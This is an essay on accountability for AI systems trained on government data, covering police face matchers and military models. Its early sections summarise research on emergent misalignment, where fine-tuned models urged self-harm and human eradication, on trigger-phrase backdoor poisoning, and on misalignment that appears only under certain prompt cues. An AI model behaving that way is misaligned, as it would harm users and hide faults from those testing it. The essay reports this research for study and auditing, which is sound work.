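At each step of fine-tuning, the vendor's software measures how far the model's results are from the labels, a number called the loss. For every weight, it then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and moves the weight that way. In symbols, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w), where w is all the weights, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is how quickly the loss changes with each weight, and η is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.

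The force's photographs and labels help determine the loss, and the vendor chooses the learning rate. But the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, also depends on the model's current weights, so the same photographs would change another vendor's base model differently. This mixes the contributions of the data and the base model from the first training step.

A face matcher uses the same weights for everyone. If a clerk has filed two men under one name, training the model to match their pictures may also raise the match scores of other pairs of strangers with similar lighting, age or skin colour.

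Narrow training can have wide effects on a language model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

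Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 examples per subject. When asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, the models gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% when the same models were trained on sound advice. These rates depend on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues, who tested eight models and 13 datasets, also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could go wrong in quite different ways.

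One explanation is that a base model has already learned patterns for many kinds of speaker from its first training, including villains and cynics. Strengthening one of those patterns is an easy way to fit a set of bad answers, but it also affects answers on every other subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that it named the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it mostly stopped the fine-tuned models from doing so. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated ones.

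The share of bad data affects whether a model becomes misaligned, but the share needed varies. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, of which only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%.

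But a low rate can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to write its answers in a format resembling the code, the rate rose to 25%. Even after later training on 10,000 benign examples, prompts with code-related cues still produced misaligned answers. An agency that tests a fine-tuned model only with general questions could therefore approve one that fails on prompts resembling the agency's own files.

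Deliberate tampering needs even less data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

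The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This is a problem for any contract that sets data quality as a percentage. A dataset of a million records could meet a 99.9% standard and still contain 1,000 bad ones, four times the number that worked in the experiments. However, Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not establish whether these would survive a company's usual safety training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them.

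### What carries over to ordinary government files

Hardly any of this research used material like a police file. Vetter and colleagues observe that every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment came from a language model. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Wang and colleagues tried real insecure code and wrong mathematics answers written by people. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned.

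Case notes typed by police officers are unlikely to turn a model malicious, even if many of them are wrong. Poisoning is also less of a concern unless it is deliberate, because clerks' mistakes rarely share a trigger phrase. But officers now draft reports with products such as Axon's Draft One, so police archives will increasingly contain text written by language models. Nobody appears to have tested whether flawed reports of that kind could turn a model malicious, as synthetic bad advice can.

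Accurate, harmless data can also make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of harmless examples matters. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), fine-tuning for medicine made one family of models safer and three others less safe. If a health ministry supplied records and the model trained on them began to answer dangerous requests, the records would have helped to cause the problem even if they were accurate. The vendor would have little excuse for not testing the model again after training it.

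Reading the files in advance is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to examine a training dataset and predict whether fine-tuning on it would make a particular fault more common. On a test set where guessing would score 50%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51%. The researchers' own method, which adds up several warning signs, reached about 70%. That might justify a closer look at a dataset, but it is weak grounds for accusing the agency of supplying a dangerous one. The researchers also measured faults with multiple-choice questions, which only approximate how a model behaves in use.

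These experiments are weak evidence of how often a face matcher will pick the wrong man, because a face matcher has no personas to strengthen and answers no requests. But the models in the experiments and the face matcher in his case both rely on shared weights, so a fault in one part of the data can affect results elsewhere.

### What researchers have found in police data

The earliest evidence on police records concerns software that predicts where crime will occur. In 2016 Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac ran a simulation using drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a product that many American police departments bought. Parts of the city, including West Oakland, had 200 times more reported drug arrests than others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive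 policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

Lum and Isaac compared the police records with estimates of where drug users lived. People do not always commit drug crimes near home, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* says that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The simulation also showed a feedback loop, in which the algorithm recommended places more strongly after officers sent there found extra crime. This would happen even if the original records were representative, so the software could distort good data as well as repeat existing flaws.

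*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), examined 13 places where police had used predictive software while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise unlawful practices. In Chicago, police records from that period went directly into the predictive system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, so little was public about the software that outsiders could not assess the risk from tainted records. Richardson and colleagues also thought vendors gave too little assurance that they separated out or corrected for such records.

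Neither Lum and Isaac nor The Markup (2021), a news organisation, traced a real prediction to a bad record. The Markup pointed out that Lum and Isaac had not used actual predictions. It analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police departments, and found that the software forecast more crime in areas with fewer white residents. These are better evidence of what the software did, but we cannot tell from the pattern alone how much of it came from the police records and how much from the algorithm.

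In more recent tests of Cognitec's face recognition algorithm, the national laboratory found that, at the lower threshold, 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned false candidates, compared with 0.4% for Black men, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports a test of another matching system on thousands of synthetic faces. At a fixed threshold, the false-match rate for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times the average.

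These tests show that the systems treat groups differently, but not why. When the Home Office changed suppliers, it said that its new algorithm had "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If the laboratory tested both algorithms on comparable pictures, most of the bias probably came from Cognitec's model rather than from the pictures that police search with.

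Police photographs can still increase false matches even if no model is trained on them. Suppose a face-matching algorithm wrongly pairs two strangers of the same ethnic group once in every 10 million comparisons, and almost never pairs strangers from different groups. If a gallery holds N faces from one group, a search for someone from that group has a 1 − (1 − f)^N chance of returning at least one false match, where f is one in 10 million. That chance is about 10% with a million such faces and about 18% with two million. If police arrest one group more often, or keep its photographs for longer, innocent people in that group face a higher risk of being falsely matched, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

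The British police's national database held "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully retained custody images, according to Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, and a former commissioner for England and Wales estimated "several million", Computer Weekly reported. The police inspectors who reported in November 2026 also found custody images that forces should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny. They found officers searching with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes the system less able to return reliable matches. A force would be responsible for keeping those images and for searching with unsuitable ones, whatever the vendor's model had learned.

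### Methods for tracing a fault

Comparing the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning shows whether fine-tuning changed it. This is easy when the changes are stored in a separate adapter file. To find out whether the data or the training process caused a change, the vendor can fine-tune a second copy with the same settings on comparable data that it knows to be good. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets, keeping the same questions but replacing the bad answers with good ones. The copies trained on good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the misalignment in those experiments.

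Wang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity, using a tool that breaks it into 2.1 million simpler patterns. They ran the same prompts through both versions and listed the patterns that had become more active. They then strengthened the leading candidates one at a time and found ten that caused malicious answers. The "toxic persona" pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any test of the answers showed a problem. An agency could use this as an early warning.

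But they were looking for a fault they already knew about, using prompts known to expose it, after a short period of fine-tuning. A real investigation may have none of these advantages. Vetter and colleagues also found that the patterns that changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most. Most importantly for accountability, a list of internal patterns does not show which photographs or case files caused the behaviour.

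A vendor can test whether government data caused a fault by leaving out the suspect data, retraining the model and checking whether the fault has gone. Because training involves chance, one repeat is not enough. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for each set of examples they removed. Their main model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after fine-tuning on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that rate, and training on a random 5% of it produced roughly the full effect.

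This result undermines the simplest test of blame. Suppose five police forces had each supplied a random fifth of that bad data. Each could correctly show that the model would have been just as bad without its share, even though the data as a whole caused the problem. A method called Data Shapley addresses this by measuring the effect of adding each contribution to many combinations of the others. Five forces would make 32 combinations, and with 12 models for each, the vendor would have to train nearly 400. With thousands of individual files the number would be far larger, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls this repeated retraining infeasible even for moderately sized models.

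Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a model's behaviour without retraining the model. For a training example m and a behaviour φ, such as the tendency to give harmful answers, the estimate is −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓₘ. Here ∇ℓₘ describes how the example pushed the weights, and ∇φ describes which changes in the weights would strengthen the behaviour. H, the curvature of the loss, measures how tightly the whole training set constrains the weights. An example scores highly if it pushed the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour and that the rest of the data constrains only weakly. Calculating H exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

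Paulo and colleagues checked such estimates by retraining. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but a vendor that deleted the highest-scoring files would still have had a badly misaligned model. The most influential examples also differed between models. A file that one vendor correctly identifies as harmful may matter much less in another vendor's model, so the harm depends partly on the model.

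Experts disagree about how far to trust methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a high score may reflect a feature that merely accompanies the one under investigation. In a face matcher, for example, a group of photographs might score highly because they all came from one station's old camera, not because of their labels. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple keyword search beats more sophisticated methods on some tests and loses to them on others.

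*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. A police force and its vendor, each with its own expert, would both have a strong incentive to do so. A court or arbitrator could reduce the problem by making them agree on a method before they see any results, and by checking the conclusion with at least a few rounds of retraining.

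All these methods depend on knowing what the training data was, which provenance records can show. In August 2026 the ICO urged police forces using face recognition to improve their data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). It asked for clear records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and whom they share it with (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). A useful record of training data would also show which version of the model each picture was used to train and which pictures the vendor threw out.

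An investigator can use a provenance record to choose which photographs to leave out when retraining the model, such as all those labelled at one station in one year. The record can also reveal that police should never have held a photograph, which is wrong even if the photograph affected no one's search. However, it cannot show that a photograph caused a false match.

### Two causes and one false match

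Suppose an independent laboratory has everything it needs for the invented case, including the vendor's base model, which outsiders rarely get. It fine-tunes one copy on the police photographs and another on a reference set of the same size whose labels it has checked. It runs both copies at a reference threshold and at the lower threshold the vendor chose. For each combination it measures the false-match rate, which here means how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a face anyway.

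| | Reference threshold | Vendor's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 1% | 2% |
| Police data | 3% | 8% |

The two changes together raise the rate by 7 percentage points. The two sides' experts both divide this increase correctly, but their results differ because they make the changes in a different order. The force's expert starts with the reference system and puts in the police data first, which takes the rate from 1% to 3%, so the data accounts for 2 points and the vendor's threshold for the other 5. The vendor's expert changes the threshold first, which takes the rate from 1% to 2%, and then puts in the data, which takes it to 8%, so the threshold accounts for 1 point and the data for 6.

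They disagree because the causes interact. The data alone adds 2 points and the threshold alone adds 1, so the other 4 of the 7 points appear only when both are present. This could easily happen in a face matcher. Wrong labels might push the scores of many pairs of strangers to just below the reference threshold, where they cause no false matches until someone lowers the threshold.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order, so the data gets (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4 points and the threshold gets (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3. This gives each cause its separate effect plus half of the 4 shared points. The shares always add up to the total, and the order of the calculation favours neither cause. But the laboratory did not measure an equal split, and it could as reasonably have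 divided the shared points in proportion to the separate effects, which would give the data about 4.7 points and the threshold about 2.3.

The Shapley result also depends on what counts as a cause. If the laboratory treated the force's labels and its choice of photographs as two causes, the force's combined share could change even though the system stayed the same. A different reference set would change all the figures.

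When causes interact, then, somebody has to choose a rule for dividing the effect into shares, and the reasons for choosing it are about responsibility. If the vendor set the threshold after training on the police data, it could have tested the combination and seen the 8%. That is a good reason to count the data first and leave the vendor with 5 points. If the force sent a new batch of photographs after the vendor had fixed the threshold and published its test results, the vendor has the better argument. The parties could write the rule into their contract before either knows which rule will suit it.

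The arrested man's question is simpler because it concerns one search. The laboratory can run the shop's picture through all four combinations of data and threshold. If his face comes up only when the police data and the vendor's lower threshold are used together, removing either one would have kept him off the list. Courts that ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" each party's conduct could then hold both responsible. If his face comes up in all four, neither the police data nor the lower threshold put him on the list. Assuming that the two changes only add false matches, this would be true of about one in eight of the people the system wrongly picks out.

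## Who is able to inspect the model and its data?

An expert would need the police photographs, the vendor's base model and a record of the settings to rerun the arrested man's search under every combination of data and threshold. The police have the photographs. The vendor has the base model and, because it hosts the system in the invented case, most of the records. Neither side gains much by collecting evidence against itself, so an outsider usually learns only what one of them chooses or is required to hand over.

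### Levels of access

An inspector could ask for four kinds of access, which answer different questions.

| Access to | What an inspector can find out | Who has it in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the system is wrong, and for which groups | Both |
| Logs and settings | What happened in one search: the version, the threshold and the scores | Mostly the vendor |
| Weights | Whether fine-tuning changed a result, and faults that ordinary tests miss | The vendor |
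| Training data and provenance records | Whether labels were wrong, and whether police should have held the pictures | The force for its own photographs, the vendor for the rest |

An inspector who sees only a model's outputs has to guess where its faults are, and could easily have approved Dubiński and colleagues' language models, which failed mainly on certain prompts. Access to the weights makes faults easier to find. For example, an inspector can use the calculation that guides training to work out how to alter a picture until the model mistakes one person for another. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes this argument, among others. A police force that is only deciding whether to buy a face matcher can manage without the weights, because a large enough test of outputs will show how often the system picks the wrong person.

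When the state supplies the training data, neither the state nor the vendor can explain a fault alone. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the model keeps confusing two faces. The vendor can see that both were filed under one name, but not whether they belong to one man whose face has changed with age or to two men whose records a clerk merged. The police force could settle that from the fingerprints it took at each arrest, but it does not know that the model confuses the faces, or whether the vendor removed those photographs before training. An auditor would need the vendor's list of the photographs it used and the force's custody records, and both sides would need to have kept the same serial number for each photograph.

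### What buyers manage to see

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues report interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities who buy or oversee technology. Three employees described vendors that refused to give them data collected on city staff or residents. The researchers found the cities through professional contacts, and most were large, so small towns probably have even less access.

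The employees disagreed about who should evaluate a system after the city starts using it. Seven thought the vendor should monitor and audit performance, while four had evaluated models themselves. The interviews were loosely structured, so others may have thought or done the same without mentioning it. Johnson and colleagues say that vendors often supplied no evaluations after deployment, but do not say how many. The vendor of one city's gunshot detection system provided neither results nor advice on how to test it, so the staff made up their own measures.

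Johnson and colleagues think public employees should do most of this work, because they know better than a vendor what matters to residents, and because a company has little reason to report bad results. Many employees doubted that they had the time or skill. One asked vendors for a standard accuracy statistic but could not tell whether the result was good. Three asked for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group and were refused. Such a refusal would leave a British police force in the same trouble as South Wales Police in Bridges.

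Cities had to sign a contract before they could try many systems, and they often acquired cheap or free tools without going through formal purchasing. One IT director, whose city required an AI review, rejected a product when the vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", but cities where reviewers could only advise went ahead with purchases despite such refusals.

Vendors' written disclosures often give little information about training data. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 questions about each product. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale. Sixteen received the top score for explaining what the product was for, but 22 received the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Another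 vendor wrote only that its model was "trained by customer staff", which left the agency to answer the question itself.

Reporting on performance was little better. Of the 39, 21 gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring it. None of the vendors that gave results had tested on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare one product's "90%" with another's.

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine vendors and ten public employees. Vendors worried that competitors would get their answers through public records requests, and one described its methods as "our edge". Many had built their product on another company's base model and could not describe its training data. The researchers conclude that agencies should use a FactSheet to start a conversation and should test products by other means. Vendors in the study held back mostly in documents they expected the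 public to read, and a vendor might well tell an agency more in confidence.

British ministers do not have a full central record either. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reports that departments have had to follow a national standard for publishing information about their algorithmic tools since February 2024. But two years later, a minister told an MP that no single compulsory system counts every AI tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

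In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, what it had discussed about its AI purchases with three government bodies responsible for technology and cyber security. The department's reply of 2 November, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), mentioned none of the three. It said that suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence", which the department assesses against security requirements. Meeting those requirements does not show that a model judges people's claims correctly.

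The Ministry of Defence described a similar situation in reply to a freedom of information request. It does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The reply concerns documents rather than weapons, but an auditor who wanted to know whether a model had influenced a policy would have to start by asking the people who wrote it.

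### The Police National Database tests

The most detailed public audit of a British police face matcher did not need the model's weights or training data. In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the Cognitec algorithm that police use with the Police National Database. The laboratory needed pictures of people whose identities were certain, so it used pictures of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The volunteers were actors, film extras and police cadets, and the pictures included custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies.

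The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three. It also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own portrait removed, so that any face the system returned was a stranger's. Without a threshold a search always returns somebody, so the laboratory counted how many of these searches returned a face at each of five thresholds.

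| Threshold | Found the right person | Returned a stranger: all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 found the right person in another 1.6% of searches. But more than ten times as many searches returned a stranger, and nearly all of the increase fell on Asian and Black people. At a higher threshold of 0.90, the system found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones, so it would miss Black suspects more often, though missing a suspect harms that person less than a false match harms a stranger.

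Wilding and Boffey reported that, at some settings, the system returned strangers almost 100 times as often for Black women as for White women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for White women was only about 0.1% and the laboratory tested only 60 Black women, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The real gallery is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's. If every comparison carried the same risk of a false match, a 2.7% rate with 180,000 pictures would rise to about 94% with 19 million. The true figure is probably lower, because false matches cluster on people with generic faces, and blurred pictures tend to score lower against everyone. Even so, the published rates may well understate how often a police search returns a stranger.

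The laboratory also calculated what would happen if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests in the figures it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 27% of the strangers who ranked first in the search results. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for, which only the police can control, can matter more than the bias in the algorithm.

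Police chiefs set the threshold and would not reveal it, but it was probably about 0.80 or below, where the differences between ethnic groups appear. According to the UK government summary of the tests, the system found the right person in more than 99% of searches at the setting police used. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at thresholds in that range.

The tests do not show why forces lost so many leads at the higher threshold. Even at 0.90, the laboratory searches found 92% of the people who were in the gallery, but the share of police searches with a possible match fell by three-quarters. Many of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong people, or stills from shop cameras may score so much lower than the volunteers' clear photographs that the higher threshold discarded real suspects too. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing the search logs with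 the outcome of each case, which the police have and the laboratory did not test. The chiefs made their decision without publishing that comparison.

Some of the problem was avoidable. The database ran a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, although the company had since released several newer ones, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men. The Home Office did not publish the laboratory's report until 4 December 2025. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners in England and Wales, said it seemed clear that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

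The Home Office answered that trained staff check every match. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury arrested two months later. The same laboratory tested Idemia's replacement algorithm, which the Home Office planned to introduce during 2026. According to the UK government summary, police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", so its fairness will still depend on who picks the setting and whether anyone outside the police can find out what the setting is.

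### When a defendant asks to see the system

People accused of crimes have the strongest reason to ask for access, and American courts have ruled differently on their requests. In State v. Loomis (2016), the defendant had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. His sentencing report included a high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will offend again, and he received six years in prison. The program's maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighed the factors, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had produced it.

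The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the criminal record used by the program, and could dispute the result. He could not examine the vendor's method. The court told judges not to let such scores decide a sentence, and required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that some studies had raised questions about racial bias. One justice, Shirley Abrahamson, complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked. A judge who reads that the method is secret still cannot know how much to discount the score.

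In State v. Arteaga (2023), a defendant won the right to information about the face-matching software that police had used to identify him. After an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, detectives sent a surveillance picture to the New York police, whose software suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked his photograph out of an array. His lawyers asked for the software's name and error rates, any edited copies of the picture, and the other candidates it returned. The trial judge refused, but an appeal court reversed that decision because the information bore on the software's reliability and so on whether Arteaga was guilty.

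Loomis and Arteaga asked for access at different stages. Loomis had already admitted offences and was contesting one of several things his judge had considered. Arteaga denied the robbery, and the police had found him through the search. The material Arteaga won would have shown how the search was carried out, which is what a defendant most needs, but not why the model scored his face so highly. He had spent more than three years in jail by the time he won it, and he later accepted a plea deal, so no jury heard about the search. The man in the invented case was released without charge and would have no right to any of this material unless he sued.

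### Classified systems

People cannot ask a court for a model's error rates if they do not know the model exists. When the UK government used AI to help analyse submissions to its defence review, it refused to name the program because doing so "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability", according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy and reliance on private contractors among the reasons to worry about human control of military AI.

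An inspector of a classified model needs a security clearance and an official's agreement that the work requires access. If an army fine-tunes a vendor's model on its own classified imagery, the ministry cannot show the images to most of the vendor's engineers, and the vendor may not tell the ministry what data it used to train the base model. The ministry will probably classify the fine-tuned weights as well, since models can sometimes reveal their training data. The military's own testers are therefore best placed to investigate an error, such as a bus labelled as an armoured vehicle.

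In 1983 the US Congress created a testing office inside the Pentagon so that someone outside the army, navy and air force would judge whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans, monitors tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services do run most of the tests, but Congress set up a separate office because the services also want the weapons. That office now has half as many people to examine systems that vendors can change far more often than they can change a tank.

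More outsiders may soon be able to inspect what the vendors hold. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, after the deadline for hiring auditors.

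An auditor working for a vendor could confirm how it trained and tested a base model, which would help every agency that uses the model. But the auditor would need the ministry's permission to examine a version that an army had fine-tuned on classified images, and the vendor would be paying for the audit. The commitments also leave out much of the police market. British police forces mainly buy face recognition from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and none of them is among the six.

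### The vendors' case for secrecy

Vendors and testers have good reasons not to publish everything. A rival who obtained a face matcher's weights would have the product, and a criminal could use them to design glasses or make-up that defeat it. Publishing the weights could also expose people in the training photographs, because researchers showed in 2015 that they could reconstruct recognisable faces from a small face-recognition model. If testers publish their test pictures, a vendor can train on them and score well without improving its product.

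Most of these objections are to publication, which inspection does not require. The American standards agency NIST has tested face matchers for years without their source code. It runs vendors' finished software on millions of government photographs that the vendors never see. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms, many of which falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as White ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap for Asian faces, which suggested that training data was part of the cause, although NIST had not seen any of that data.

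A police force and its vendor could use the same arrangement for a fine-tuned model. The vendor would send the software, and the force would send the photographs and custody records, to a laboratory that neither controls. GSA's March draft more simply let agencies test the live system themselves, and its June draft protected source code and weights.

Some defendants would want to inspect a program's code as well as test its outputs, because some faults are easier to find in the code. In 2016 a defence expert examined a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had developed, and found that it dropped some data from its calculations without alerting its users. The vendor of another DNA program, TrueAllele, told a New Jersey court that its code was a trade secret and wanted the defence's expert to accept liability of $1 million if the code leaked. In State v. Pickett (2021) the court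 ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that companies routinely hand trade secrets to competitors under such orders in commercial lawsuits, so courts should not give those secrets more protection against a defendant facing prison.

The security argument is strongest against releasing weights, but an inspector can examine those on the vendor's own machines. It is a weak reason to hide error rates or a threshold. Knowing that police use a threshold of 0.80 would hardly help a burglar, who can do little to change how a shop camera's picture scores against a custody photograph. But Black women would have learned from it that the police were using a setting at which, in the laboratory's tests, one search in ten returned strangers.

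An inspection also goes out of date when a host replaces the model. The laboratory could record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The vendor's system could then write the same code into the log of every search, next to the threshold. The code would reveal nothing about how the model works, but a lawyer could compare the one on a client's printout with the laboratory's record to check whether the model that picked out the client was the one the laboratory had tested.

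## Who controls a model trained for the military?

If accountability follows control, it depends more on who decided what a model would learn, which requests it would refuse and what soldiers could use it for than on who owns the model file. A matching hash can prove which version an army was running when it fired on the wrong vehicle, but not who made those decisions. When a ministry adapts a commercial model for military use, it shares the decisions with the company that built it, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense and one of its main AI suppliers went to court over the terms.

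### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more video than its analysts could watch. It chose and supplied the footage, had people label the cars, buildings and people in it, and hired companies, including Google, to train models that could find such objects automatically. The companies decided how to train the models.

The companies could not finish the software without the military. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, told the news site Defense One in 2017 that the software needed adjusting in its first days at a new location, which might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the places in the training footage. Only the military could decide where to fly the drones and collect new video.

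In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on the project. The procurement lawyer Trope quotes the letter at length in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. A Google executive had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. An assurance to staff does not bind a customer, and the employees answered that the military could easily use the technology to help with those tasks after delivery.

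Trope doubts that Google could have quit the contract early. Standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and the Pentagon consults records of suppliers' past performance before awarding new work. Google's contract is not public, so this is an informed guess. Google finished the contract and did not seek another, and other companies continued the project. Its control over how the military used its work was limited to deciding whether to renew. Google could fairly be held accountable for how well its models recognised a car, but hardly for what a commander did with the information.

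### Training on classified data

Until recently, the language models on the Pentagon's classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train military versions of their models on classified material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. According to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which quotes the report, a company would bring a copy of its model to a data centre accredited for secret work. The department would still own the data, though company staff with security clearances might see it in rare cases.

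The Pentagon intended to try the method on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

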